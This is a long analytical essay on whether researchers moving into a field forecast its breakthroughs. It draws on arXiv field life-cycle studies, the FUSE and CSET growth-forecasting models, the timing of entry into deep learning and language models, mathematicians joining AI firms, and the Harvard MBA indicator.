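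Money may have been the reason people came, but those people may still have brought in the new methods. The author count helps prediction, though, only if it improves on a forecast that already includes the budget. Anderson and colleagues didn't test this, and they had no comparable field without government evaluations. Statistical methods might have spread without the evaluations as digital text and computing power became cheaper. Retention rose again from 2002 to 2008, and Anderson and colleagues suggest that funding and demand from industry may explain that rise too.

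### Who arrives early

The kind of people who enter a field might also indicate its prospects. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (Singh, Barme and colleagues, 2021) studied this in nearly 1.5 million papers from arXiv, a public repository where researchers post papers before or alongside formal publication. Authors label each paper with one or more of 175 fields. Singh and colleagues kept the 72 fields that had at least ten years of activity and a single peak with at least three years of data on either side.

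They measured each field by its share of all papers posted that year, because the whole repository was doubling every six years. They then fitted a Gumbel curve, which rises steeply and falls slowly:

G(t) = (1/β) · e^(−(t−α)/β) · e^(−e^(−(t−α)/β))

Here t is the number of years since the field's first paper, α is the year of the peak and β sets how wide the curve is. The curve fitted 66 of the 72 fields acceptably. About 37% of the area under the curve lies before the peak and 63% after, so by this measure most of a field's activity comes after its share has started to fall.

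Once α and β are known, fields that develop at very different speeds can be compared on one time scale, (t−α)/β. Singh and colleagues divided this scale into five stages, using the fractions of the curve that are traditional in adoption studies. The last column shows the years for an invented field that peaks in year 12 with β = 4.

| Stage | Part of the curve | Years in the example |
|---|---|---|
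| Creation | First 2.5% | Before 6.8 |
| Adoption | 2.5% to 16% | 6.8 to 9.6 |
| Peak | 16% to 50% | 9.6 to 13.5 |
| Early decay | 50% to 84% | 13.5 to 19.0 |
| Late decay | Last 16% | After 19.0 |

If a distinctive kind of author appears in the creation stage, a forecaster in this example would have more than five years' notice of the peak. Singh and colleagues found large differences between the people who wrote at the beginning and those who wrote at the end.

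| Average | Creation | Late decay |
|---|---|---|
| Authors per paper | 2 | 4.5 |
| Fields per paper | 2.36 | 2.05 |
| Fields over an author's career | 16.9 | 7.9 |
| Papers over an author's career | 55 | 27 |
| Point reached in the author's career | 8% | 60% |

The early authors worked in small teams, were near the start of their careers and covered a wide range of topics. They also combined fields that rarely appear together. This fits the idea that new fields begin when a few people combine distant subjects.

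Some of these measures include work that authors did after entering the field. "Fields over an author's career" counts fields the author entered later. Someone who joined a new field in 1995 had 23 years to work in others before the data ended in 2018, while someone who joined an old field in 2016 had two. The measure of career papers has the same problem, and it makes early authors look junior because most of their papers were still to come. Singh and colleagues compared their results with random reshuffling of papers among stages, but that doesn't remove the problem, since a field's early stages also fall in earlier years.

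Survivorship bias probably adds to the effect. Singh and colleagues could follow only authors who had registered an ORCID, a personal identifier for researchers that launched in 2012. People who wrote one paper on a new field in the 1990s and then left research would rarely have registered. The early authors in the sample would therefore mostly be those who kept publishing, which would make early authors as a group seem more productive than they were.

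A forecaster could use two of the findings, those on small teams and on papers that mix distant fields, because both traits are visible on the day a paper appears and don't depend on career totals. It would be harder to tell what stage a field is in. The stages depend on α and β, which Singh and colleagues could estimate only because each field's peak had already passed. They excluded any field whose share was still rising after 2015, so the sample can't cover a boom in progress. It also has no failures in the usual sense, because every arXiv field is a category large enough for the repository to have given it a label.

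Papers from the adoption stage received the most citations from elsewhere in the repository, even when Singh and colleagues counted only the first five years after publication. The researchers suggest that these may be foundational papers that later attracted others to the field. If so, most authors join a field after its foundational papers are published.

Growth may be less smooth than a Gumbel curve implies. *Deeper into innovation forecasting*, a conference paper, argues that most fields go through bursts in which activity grows about a hundredfold in roughly a year. It suggests that scientists migrating from nearby fields may be one cause. If so, authors could be moving in only months before a burst, and yearly publication data would probably miss that lead.

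### FUSE and a standard for forecasts

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency for US intelligence, started the Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE) program. Several teams used papers and patents in English and Chinese to try to predict, two to five years ahead, which areas of science and technology would emerge. *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020) describes what went wrong in the program. Dewey Murdick was its founding manager.

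The hardest part of FUSE was deciding what would count as a good forecast. The teams tried comparing their rankings with expert opinion and with the later use of technical terms. Very small topics were a problem because a few extra papers produced enormous growth rates. Information from after the forecast date also leaked into the data used to build the systems, which makes a forecast look better than it could have been at the time. *Keeping Pace with the Frontier* (Murdick and Klavans, 2026) reports that FUSE ended in 2017 and that none of its teams fully met the accuracy requirements.

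The standard that came out of it has two parts. At least 33% of the topics on the forecast list should turn out to grow, which is called precision. The list should also include at least 50% of all the topics that grow, which is called recall. Klavans and colleagues explain in the preprint of their paper that this was an estimate of the least accurate forecast an analyst would still find useful. A single number combines the two, the Critical Success Index (CSI), which meteorologists use to score storm warnings:

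CSI = hits / (hits + false alarms + misses)

If four topics grow and the forecaster names six, two of them correctly, the forecast has two hits, four false alarms and two misses. The critical success index (CSI) is hits divided by the total of all three, so here it is 2/8, or 25%. The score leaves out topics that were not forecast to grow and did not grow. These are the great majority, and counting them would make a forecaster who predicted nothing look very accurate.

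### The 2020 forecasts

Klavans and colleagues sorted tens of millions of papers into about 100,000 research communities, each a group of papers that cite one another. They defined a community's growth as exceptional if its share of the world's papers rose by at least 8% a year from its previous peak to three years after the forecast. A community at its peak when the forecast was made would have to increase its share by 26%. One that had peaked two years earlier would have to end up 47% above that peak, so recovering from a slump isn't enough to qualify.

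They tested ten indicators. Four described the community's life cycle, three its presence in leading journals and three its size. None of the ten counted authors, new or otherwise. The four that survived went into one score:

score = 0.292 · stage + 0.473 · paper recency + 0.100 · change in reference recency + 0.113 · top-journal papers

Each indicator is measured in standard deviations from the average community. "Stage" is highest if the community is at its peak now, and falls with each year since the peak. "Paper recency" is high if most of the community's papers are new. The third indicator compares the age of the works the community cites now with the age of those it cited in the past, to detect an old community that has started building on newer discoveries. The last is the number of papers the community has in 250 leading journals.

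In 2014 the top computing community was software-defined networking, a way of controlling computer networks through software. It scored 3.47 on stage, 5.03 on paper recency, 0.54 on the change in references and 3.12 on top journals. The weighted sum was 3.80, about three fifths of it from paper recency. The community's share of papers then grew by 45.9% a year.

The winning indicators mostly measure momentum. Among communities with at least 20 papers a year, 18% of those at their peak in 2013 went on to exceptional growth, compared with 7% of those one year past their peak and below 1% of those three or more years past it. The score is therefore closer to a sophisticated baseline than to a test of talent flow. Community size added almost nothing once the other indicators were included.

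Klavans and colleagues tested the score on two maps of science, one made from papers published up to 2012 and extended later, the other from papers published up to 2018. These are the results for forecasts from 2014.

| Field | Precision, 2012 map | Recall, 2012 map | Precision, 2018 map | Recall, 2018 map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biochemistry | 42.1% | 62.2% | 37.5% | 55.9% |
| Computing | 42.9% | 64.5% | 48.2% | 72.7% |
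| Applied physics | 45.9% | 68.3% | 44.9% | 67.4% |
| Medicine | 35.4% | 51.3% | 39.8% | 59.0% |
| Infectious disease | 31.0% | 42.9% | 39.0% | 57.1% |
| Engineering | 33.9% | 50.3% | 37.4% | 55.7% |
| Sustainability | 30.7% | 45.5% | 27.8% | 41.7% |
| Basic physics | 35.7% | 50.0% | 24.0% | 35.3% |
| Civics | 19.7% | 29.7% | 30.1% | 45.5% |

Six of the nine fields met the standard on each map, though not the same six. Basic physics passed on the 2012 map with only ten growing communities, five of which were on the forecast list. The results are much stronger for computer vision and language, the discipline closest to AI. On the 2012 map, 43 of its 522 communities grew exceptionally, and the forecast list of 65 included 33 of them, giving a CSI of 44% and a precision six times the base rate.

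These figures are impressive, but the tests were easier than real forecasting. Klavans and colleagues set the length of each list at 1.5 times the number of communities that grew, which nobody knows in advance. They also chose the weights using outcomes from 2013 and 2014 on the 2012 map, so the 2014 results on that map aren't an out-of-sample test. With four weights and more than 160,000 observations, overfitting is probably slight. But the test can't show whether the weights would stop working when conditions change, which was the usual failure in Stock and Watson's economic forecasts.

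The 2018 map has a different flaw, because citations from after 2014 helped determine which papers were grouped together in 2014. The forecast from 2012 on the 2012 map avoids both problems, and its CSI was below 25%. Klavans and colleagues couldn't explain a dip in the scores from 2010 to 2012, but they suspect it came from how later papers were added to the map or from a fault in the grouping method.

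They also left out communities with fewer than 20 papers in the forecast year. When they included these communities, neither map reached a CSI of 25% in any year. Small communities are noisy, since growing from five papers to seven counts as exceptional. But early movement would be most informative when only five people have just entered a topic, and this method can't reliably forecast growth in topics that small.

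### Performance in use

A forecast made public before its outcome provides a better test. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) built a similar four-input model into its Map of Science, a public tool run by its Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). ETO's *Documentation* lists the inputs as the recency of a cluster's articles, the recency of citations, the number of articles in top venues and past growth, so the model again includes no input about authors.

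At one point, CSET counted 50,076 clusters that had grown by at least 8% a year over the previous three years, but only 4,187 that the model predicted would have extreme growth over the next three. AI-related clusters made up 14% of the clusters predicted to have extreme growth and 8% of those that had already grown.

The model's predictions were also mostly wrong. ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* reports that its precision over time was only about 10%. In the historical data that ETO used to build a replacement, just under 9% of clusters had extreme growth. If the same base rate applied to the clusters the old model covered, its predictions were hardly better than picking clusters at random. The base rate may have been lower, since the old model covered only clusters with at least 20 recent articles, but the drop from the 2020 results is still large. That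 drop should make forecasters wary of any talent-flow indicator that has succeeded only on old data.

The replacement is a neural network with 141 inputs, including publication trends, document types, the age of the cluster and the number of collaborations between countries. ETO reports huge gains in predictive power. However, it tested the network on a held-out 20% of clusters rather than on later years. When the network made a test forecast for 2018, it had already been trained on other clusters' outcomes from that year. A change that affected all of science, such as the pandemic, would have been in its training data. A fairer test is under way, because the July 2026 update uses data through 2025 to predict growth in 2026–2028. The clusters predicted to grow include ones on vision-language models for controlling robots and on AI agents for space exploration.

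### Whether counting authors would help

Klavans and colleagues wrote that when a community stops growing, more researchers are leaving than entering, but that they had no measure that could anticipate mass entry or exit. They also hadn't examined the ages of new entrants or of people who stopped publishing. They considered this a promising direction for research.

Part of the reason for the omission is theoretical. Klavans and colleagues followed the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who thought of a research community as perhaps a hundred people working on a shared problem. One researcher may belong to several such communities, so Klavans and colleagues grouped papers by citation rather than grouping people. An analyst could still count the authors in each group afterward.

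The follow-up work tested many more indicators. Boyack and Klavans (2022), in *Data for "An Improved Practical Approach to Forecasting Exceptional Growth in Research"*, published 81 of them for 20,747 clusters, with outcomes three and four years after 2016. Forecasts for the same number of communities later improved from an accuracy of 32.2 to 39.6. If these are CSI percentages and the list was again 1.5 times the number of growing communities, recall rose from about 61% to 71%. The gain came from smoothing the "inertial" indicators, which in effect extend a topic's recent level and trend, and from letting each of 26 fields use its own two best indicators out of 123. The best indicators varied a good deal between fields. The improvement therefore provides no evidence that an influx of authors gives earlier warning.

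Murdick and Klavans also attribute the largest gains since FUSE to better maps of research communities, not to better indicators. If a map groups the wrong papers together, it will assign people to the wrong topics, and an apparent influx of researchers may be an error in the map.

Murdick and Klavans's 2026 model starts with nine variables, including the cumulative number of authors and the rate at which authors leave. It measures each in four ways, such as its latest value and its growth rate, which gives 36 candidate measures. Growth in the cumulative author count roughly measures new entrants, so this model comes closer than its predecessors to testing talent flow. The selection kept 28 candidates and dropped eight. Because eight of the original 36 concern authors, the totals alone don't show whether any author measure was kept. Murdick and Klavans attribute the model's predictive power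 largely to long-term citation flows between communities.

The model also predicts how many citations a community's papers will receive on average. It explains 67% of the variation between communities on the map for 2018 and 73% on the map for 2021. When Murdick and Klavans applied the 2021 equations to the 2018 communities, the equations still explained 60%. This shows that the relationship is fairly stable, but the test used a later fit to predict an earlier outcome. For total citations, they did apply the 2018 equations to 2021, and the equations kept almost all of their explanatory power. Total citations are easier to predict, though, because a large community usually stays large.

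An analyst could test whether data on authors improves the forecast by adding the number of new entrants in the forecast year to the 2020 score, then comparing the CSI with and without this number on later years that weren't used to choose the weights. The comparison should include small communities and separate beginners from established researchers, because a wave of doctoral students may reflect last year's funding, while experienced researchers who leave a successful line of work are taking a larger risk. Nobody made this comparison for the forecasts described here.

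### Growth without breakthroughs

Even if counting new entrants improved these forecasts, it might help predict only papers, not breakthroughs. Klavans and colleagues give an example from materials science. In 2004, physicists found a scalable way to make graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Over the next several years, large numbers of researchers moved to graphene from related topics such as carbon nanotubes, and many of the communities they left began to decline. New communities later formed around applications such as batteries, again with researchers who already had suitable equipment. The migration could have helped someone in 2006 predict the growth of graphene research, but not the 2004 result, which started the migration.

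The forecasts for AI have a similar limitation. Eight of the ten computing communities that scored highest in 2014 grew exceptionally, including those on the internet of things and direct communication between mobile devices. But none of the ten was about deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks), which was already changing AI. In 2018 Klavans and colleagues ranked communities in computer vision and language. The top ten included generative adversarial networks (a method for producing realistic images), convolutional networks, image captioning and word embedding. The transformer, which had appeared the year before, was not in any of the labels, although papers on it may have been in a community with another name.

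Murdick and Klavans trace what happened next on a different map, where only nine communities dealt with language models in 2018. Just one of them contained the early work on pre-trained models that researchers would soon cite heavily. By 2024 there were 92 communities dealing with language models. A 2018 community on generative adversarial networks for image editing had split by 2021 into groups working on video repair, biometric security and other problems. Murdick and Klavans conclude that their model can separate areas of higher and lower impact but isn't precise enough to forecast individual breakthroughs.

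A large inflow of researchers might slow some kinds of progress. Johan Chu and James Evans found in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021) that very large fields replace their most-cited papers more slowly. One explanation is that when far more papers appear than anyone can read, researchers rely on the famous ones, and new ideas have trouble getting enough attention to compete. If so, a forecaster who sees many researchers entering a topic can expect more papers, but not necessarily that new ideas will displace old ones sooner. Citation rankings are an imperfect measure of progress, because a breakthrough can change what is possible without overtaking the standard references. Progress in large fields may also be slower because researchers have already made the easier discoveries, in which case the inflow isn't the cause.

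## Did students and researchers enter AI before or after its advances?

In deep learning, language models and AI for mathematics, a few specialists started early, but most people arrived after a result that everyone could see. All three fields have had advances with clear dates, so a forecaster can check when people moved relative to them.

### Deep learning

For decades most AI researchers dismissed neural networks. According to *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières), the rival "symbolic" school, which built programs from explicit rules and logic, long mocked and ostracized the approach. In 2004 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) to start a program on neural computation. Its other early members included Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Ruslan Salakhutdinov (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey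 Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). The program's first summer school, in 2005, had 28 participants.

| Year | Movement of people | Technical result |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2005 | CIFAR program and summer school begin | |
| 2006 | Interest in neural networks revives | A new way to train deep networks |
| 2007 | Deep learning researchers meet for an afternoon before the NIPS workshops | |
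| 2009–2010 | Workshops at two leading conferences, ICML and NIPS | |
| 2012 | | AlexNet wins the ImageNet contest |
| 2015 | Author numbers at top AI conferences start to rise | |

The CIFAR group formed before both results, but the wider revival came after the first one. In *Back from NIPS 2006*, Corfield (2006) wrote that neural networks had seemed outdated and that most of his colleagues used kernel methods, a rival family of techniques. The new training method had changed people's minds.

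Deep learning was still marginal the next year. NIPS's *Neuro Thursday* lists a three-and-a-half-hour "satellite meeting" on deep learning, held the afternoon before the main workshops. The blog post *NIPS workshops extended to 3 days* says the extra day was added because there were too many interesting workshops to fit into two. A reader asked in reply why the organizers had turned down the deep learning proposal.

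A forecaster in 2010 could have found some signs of growth. ICML (2009) described a "notable advance" in the field when it announced a workshop, and *Deep Learning and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, the abstract for a 2010 NIPS workshop, reported "a lot of interest" in recent years. But people who organize a workshop usually think their topic is doing well, and many other topics had workshops too. To predict what was coming, the forecaster would have needed to know how often such topics go on to transform their field.

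The names were more informative. An attendee's blog post, *NIPS 2010* (2010), lists seven panelists at that workshop, four of whom (Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Ng) were founders or early members of the CIFAR program. A forecaster who trusted this group's judgment would have been right about deep learning.

However, that forecaster would not have known when the breakthrough would come. Hinton had joined CIFAR in 1987, and wrote in *Scientific American* in 1992 that research on neural networks would succeed "sooner or later". A forecaster who followed Hinton would have expected a breakthrough for 25 years. The forecaster would also have needed a reason to trust this group over the equally distinguished researchers who preferred kernel methods. Sandusky's list is little help with that, because CIFAR compiled it after the field had succeeded and it names people who became famous.

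The group was also partly wrong about how the breakthrough would happen. The 2010 workshop was about learning from unlabeled data. AlexNet, the network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered in the 2012 ImageNet contest, learned from about 1.2 million labeled photographs. Its top five guesses missed the right answer for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Krizhevsky and Sutskever were Hinton's students, and a list of leading researchers in 2010 would probably have left them out.

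Most students and researchers entered AI after its advances. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 106,622 papers from 13 top conferences and found that the number of authors began to rise in 2015, three years after AlexNet. The number of papers also grew faster after 2015. Attendance at NIPS (now NeurIPS) rose from under 2,000 in 2012 to about 8,000 in 2017, and in 2018 the main conference sold out in less than 12 minutes.

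Li, Jin and colleagues date the acceleration in citations to 2013, but they appear to count citations by the year the cited paper was published, not the year it was cited. A 2013 paper could have received most of its citations from people who entered the field in 2017, so the 2013 date doesn't show that interest rose before the new authors arrived.

Training time probably explains much of the three-year delay. A student impressed by AlexNet in October 2012 could apply for a doctorate that December, begin in autumn 2013 and publish a first conference paper in 2014 or 2015. Doctoral applications would therefore have signalled the growth in authors earlier than papers did, but still after the breakthrough.

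### Language models

The public release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 gives a sharp date for the language model boom. In *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*, Movva, Balachandar and colleagues (2023) looked at who wrote about these models before and after that date. They searched 418,000 computer science and statistics papers for terms such as "language model", "BERT" and "ChatGPT", and found 16,979 papers from January 2018 to September 2023. They defined new authors as those with no earlier paper in arXiv's language processing category.

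In 2022, 41% of first authors and 29% of last authors were new. In 2023, the shares were 50% and 39%. Last authors often head research groups, so senior people were entering as well as students.

The share of new authors was not an early sign of this. It was flat or falling in the four years after 2018, while the technology was improving quickly. In 2020, for example, OpenAI published GPT-3, a model that could do many tasks after seeing a few examples. The number of new authors rose each year, but so did the number of experienced ones. The share had last been this high in 2018, when BERT and other early models were starting to prove useful. That high share also looks like a response to an advance, but the data starts in 2018, so it doesn't show what the share was before.

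Many of the new authors were using language models rather than developing them. Movva and colleagues found that new authors wrote more about applications of ChatGPT, the natural sciences and models that process images, often in their home fields. Experienced authors wrote more about how models reason and how to make them smaller. Of the 2,746 new first authors in 2023, 57% had already published in another field, most often computer vision or machine learning. The search terms also affect this result, because someone who tested ChatGPT in a classroom would count as a new language model author but could not have written that paper in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

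Experienced researchers seem to have reacted sooner, although their reaction was to change where they published. In *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, Jurgens (2026) followed 4,181 established researchers in natural language processing (NLP). Until 2020 they published roughly 80% of their papers at NLP conferences. By 2025 this had fallen to 63%, while the share at general machine learning conferences rose from about 4% in 2015 to 31% in 2025. Jurgens tested several dates for the turning point and found that it fell between 2020 and 2022, after GPT-3 and mostly before ChatGPT.

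A forecaster in 2022 could have inferred from this that specialists thought the important work was happening elsewhere. But GPT-3 and several other major papers had already appeared at machine learning conferences, so the researchers were partly following published results. Jurgens also found that the shift came more from researchers sending similar work to different venues than from changes in what they studied. One likely motive is citations, since Jurgens estimates that a paper at a general machine learning conference receives 75–118% more citations than it would have at an NLP conference.

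Jurgens excluded 1,222 of the 5,403 researchers who met the sample's other criteria because they published no NLP paper in 2021–2026. Some had probably left research. Others may have joined companies that keep their work secret, and their departure might have been the most useful signal for a forecaster.

### Migrants and entrants in computer science

Two studies from October 2026 cover far more people. They measure different things, and neither matches Movva and colleagues' measure.

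| Study | Who counts | Who may also be included |
|---|---|---|
| Movva and colleagues | Authors of language model papers with no earlier arXiv paper on language processing | People testing ChatGPT in their own fields |
| Lu and colleagues | Authors whose main subfield changes from one active year to the next | People who work in two subfields all along |
| Li, Niu and colleagues | Authors active in 2025 whose first arXiv computer science paper came after 2021 | Experienced researchers who had published elsewhere |

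In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) sorted 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990–2025 into AI, systems and theory. They labelled each author by the subfield in which that author published most each year, and counted any change from the author's previous active year as a migration. Someone who wrote three AI papers and two systems papers one year, then two AI and three systems papers the next, would therefore count as having migrated out of AI.

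Lu and colleagues found 918,862 migrations, of which 53.8% (about 494,000) were into AI and the rest (about 424,000) were into systems or theory. Even if all the moves into systems or theory had come from AI, AI would still have gained about 70,000 people overall, so labels flipping back and forth do not explain all of the inflow.

The timing is less helpful, because AI had a net inflow in every year from 1990 to 2025, including the years when neural networks were out of favor. A forecaster who treated a net inflow as a sign of a coming breakthrough would have predicted one every year. Inflow would be a useful sign only if it sped up before breakthroughs and not at other times. It is hard to tell whether it did from the yearly rates that Lu and colleagues plot, because they combine people who switched subfields with people publishing for the first time.

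Lu and colleagues also used the Gini coefficient to measure how concentrated research was on a few keywords. The coefficient is 0 when all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 when a few dominate. It stayed near 0.26 until 2017, then rose to 0.33 within eight years. They link the change to the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in June 2017, but that year is probably too early for the transformer to have changed the vocabulary of all computer science. The rise could instead be a delayed effect of deep learning. The exact year it began is uncertain because the plotted line is a three-year average.

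The paper describes the typical migrant into AI as a mid-career researcher of moderately high standing. The likelihood of moving peaks at the 82nd percentile of past output and at an "age" of 31.8. However, the paper defines age as years since the author's first publication, which would put the peak more than three decades into a career, too late to be mid-career. Until someone resolves this inconsistency, forecasters shouldn't use the result to decide whose moves to watch.

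Lu and colleagues argue that each breakthrough draws people in so completely that the field runs short of the varied ideas it needs for the next one. If they are right, a large inflow into AI would be a bad sign for the next breakthrough, though it may still lead to more papers. They counted an idea as active if the noun for it had come into steady use and had not been absent for three years. The number of active ideas fell below its fitted ceiling slightly after AlexNet and sharply after the transformer. But nouns are a crude measure of ideas, and language models that did far more than their predecessors arrived during the transformer period. Lu and colleagues also say that publication data can't reliably identify which line of research will start the next cycle, but they don't report a forecasting test of this.

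*Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) covers everyone who posted a computer science paper on arXiv in 2021 or 2025.

| Group | Authors | Papers per author in 2025, with credit shared among coauthors |
|---|---|---|
| First arXiv computer science paper after 2021, active in 2025 | 203,928 | 0.33 |
| Entered before 2021, absent in 2021, active in 2025 | 36,574 | 0.49 |
| Active in both years | 68,081 | 0.99 |
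| Active in 2021, absent in 2025 | 87,539 | |

The number of active computer science authors on arXiv almost doubled, from about 156,000 in 2021 to 309,000 in 2025, and 66% of those active in 2025 were new entrants. That share alone does not show a rush into the field after ChatGPT, because the entrants arrived over four years and turnover on arXiv is always high. Of the authors active in 2021, 56% posted nothing in computer science in 2025. If new and returning authors had only replaced them, with no growth in the total, they would have made up 56% of the 2025 total, but they made up 78%.

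Roughly three-quarters of the people who entered AI between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere, most often in computer science. But the fastest-growing groups were people with no earlier publications and people who had published only outside computer science. Both grew about three times as fast as the group with earlier computer science papers.

Larger teams also add names to the count. The average arXiv computer science paper had 2.6 authors in 2010–2012 and 4.8 in 2023–2025. Some of the new names may belong to people who contributed little and will not publish again. Newcomers whose first paper included an established computer scientist were 19 percentage points more likely to publish again within three years than those on all-newcomer teams. Together with the reported ratio of 1.37 between the two groups' rates, this gap implies that about 71% and 52% published again. This fits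 the contagion model, but established researchers may also choose more committed students.

Li, Niu and colleagues found that growth in the number of authors accounts for nearly all the growth in papers, both over the long run and between 2022 and 2025. Every entrant has, by definition, written a paper, so this doesn't show what caused the growth or what came first.

A before-and-after comparison can also make an old trend look like an effect of ChatGPT. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.5 million papers in five disciplines from 2015 to 2025 and found that most trends from before 2023 continued, though computer science teams in Asia began growing significantly faster. The number of entrants after 2022 should therefore be compared with a continuation of the earlier trend, not with the number in 2021.

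### Mathematics

In mathematics, some researchers joined AI companies before the big results of 2026. Sébastien Bubeck, who had worked on the mathematics of optimization and machine learning, left Microsoft for OpenAI in October 2024. In December 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the number theorist Ken Ono was leaving the University of Virginia for Axiom Math, a start-up that builds AI for mathematics.

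The results came quickly after that. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, list four:

- In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.
- In August OpenAI announced ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science.
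- In September came an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.
- In October OpenAI released solutions to more than 700 other open problems.

Bubeck moved 19 months before the May result, and Ono moved about five months before it. These moves are the best evidence here that movement is a leading indicator, but the evidence isn't strong. Ono's employer did not produce the May result. Both moves also followed a public advance in July 2024, when Google DeepMind's systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of a silver medalist. The two examples may also have been selected in hindsight, because both people are prominent and their moves made the news.

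Even without private information, companies had reasons to hire mathematicians. A mathematician can choose suitable problems, spot errors in a proof and explain what a model is doing wrong. The hires may therefore have sped up the results even if none of the mathematicians knew the results were coming.

Eminent mathematicians who stayed in universities would have been a poor guide to AI's progress. In February 2026 the blog Computational Complexity (2026) quoted Martin Hairer, a Fields Medal winner, as saying that mathematics was "quite 'safe'" because language models had not produced a new idea. The blogger broadly agreed, comparing AI to an early graduate student, but warned that this could change quickly, because a few months earlier the blogger would have said that AI had yet to prove a new theorem, and that was no longer true. The unit distance result came three months after the post.

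Younger mathematicians changed their expectations after the results. Brandenberger and colleagues surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from nearly 60 institutions between 17 September and 8 October 2026. When asked how the probability of staying in academic mathematics had changed "over the last couple of months", 69.9% said it had gone down. Almost all of them answered before OpenAI's October release, so the figure mostly reflects the advances up to September.

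The question measures the direction of a change but not its size, so someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% would have given the same answer as someone who had decided to quit. The survey also spread through department mailing lists and word of mouth, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. Brandenberger and colleagues call it an informal temperature check, not a rigorous study.

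Many of these people would have left anyway. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) gives a rough figure of 53% for the share who leave academia at the end of their doctorate. If 60% of this group eventually leave, that should be compared with a baseline of roughly that size. Those who leave won't all go to AI companies. One respondent was considering a move into AI safety, and another wondered about studying something more applied. A wave of departures from mathematics in 2027 would be a lagging indicator of what AI could do in 2026.

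### Students and their first jobs

Enrolment in computer science has moved in the opposite direction from AI progress at least twice. After the dot-com crash, the number of students newly choosing a computer science major at US universities with doctoral programs roughly halved, from about 16,000 in autumn 2000 to 8,000 in autumn 2007, according to the Computing Research Association. The new method for training deep networks appeared in 2006, near the bottom of that slump.

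Computer science enrolment fell again just before the advances of 2026. At the University of California, it dropped by 3% in 2024 and 6% in 2025, the San Francisco Chronicle reported. In a Computing Research Association survey in autumn 2025, 62% of the computing departments that responded said their undergraduate numbers had fallen. The declines may partly reflect fears that AI will take over entry-level programming jobs, in which case progress in AI was driving students away from computer science.

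Some of the missing students may have chosen AI degrees instead of computer science. San Diego was the only University of California campus where computer science enrolment grew, and it had just introduced an AI major. A count of computer science students would miss people who move to a new AI degree, and they would appear as newcomers in a count of AI students even if they take almost the same courses.

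Most undergraduates never do research, and those who do will take years to publish. The 2025 decline is therefore weak evidence about AI progress in 2026, but it could reduce the supply of researchers around 2030, which would matter if companies still need as many by then. As in the cobweb model, students may just be responding to the current job market.

The first jobs of new AI PhDs are a better guide to where research is happening. In 2011, 40.9% of them in the United States and Canada went into industry and 41.6% into academia, according to Stanford University's AI Index for 2024. By 2022 the shares were 70.7% and 20.0%. Most of this shift came after AlexNet showed what deep learning could do, and higher pay was one of the attractions. But it came before ChatGPT, so a forecaster in 2022 could have concluded that the next big advance was more likely to come from a company than from a university.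 The forecaster could have reached the same conclusion by extending the trend in who was building the largest models.

### The Harvard MBA indicator

Ray Soifer, a banking analyst with a Harvard MBA, proposed a stock market indicator that treats a rush of talent into finance as a bad sign. It uses the share of each year's Harvard Business School graduates who take "market-sensitive" jobs, in areas such as investment banking, trading, private equity and venture capital. A share above 30% is a long-term signal to sell stocks, and a share below 10% is a signal to buy.

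The reasoning is that business graduates follow money, so they crowd into finance after it has paid well for some time, which tends to be late in a boom. On this view, the graduates don't know anything that other people don't, and their choices are useful only because they come late.

The indicator's supporters point out that it gave sell signals in 1987 and 2000, when famous market declines began. As long-term advice, though, only the 2000 signal was right. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose from about 304 at the end of June 1987 to 885 ten years later. An investor who sold that June and stayed out would have avoided the October crash but missed a near tripling of prices. After the 2000 signal, the index fell from about 1,455 to 1,031 over ten years.

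Two signals are also easy to get right by luck. Suppose one year in five is followed by a serious market fall. Two randomly chosen years would both be followed by a fall 4% of the time, so someone who tried 25 useless indicators should expect to find one with a perfect record. A proper test would also have to include the years above 30% when no crash followed, and would require Soifer to have chosen his thresholds before seeing the outcomes.

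Even a reliable indicator based on business graduates' career choices would predict stock prices, which can fall while a technology keeps improving. Internet companies lost most of their value after 2000, but the internet kept spreading. If business graduates were now rushing into AI, that might be a reason to worry about AI stock prices, but it would be weak evidence about whether the next model will be better.

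The indicator also makes it harder to test whether talent is a good guide to progress. If experienced researchers moving into AI are a good sign and graduates rushing in are a warning, then someone who decides afterward which group mattered can explain any outcome.

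## What happened to research when scientists were forced to move

Sébastien Bubeck joined OpenAI 19 months before one of its models disproved the unit distance conjecture. He may have helped produce the result, or he may have joined because OpenAI was already the most likely place for such a result. Researchers who can choose tend to go to topics and employers that are about to do well, which economists call selection, so progress would often follow their arrival even if they contributed nothing.

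Comparing universities has the same problem, because better laboratories make professors more productive and also improve their students' results (Waldinger 2010). An analyst who can't fully measure laboratory quality will attribute some of its effect to the professors.

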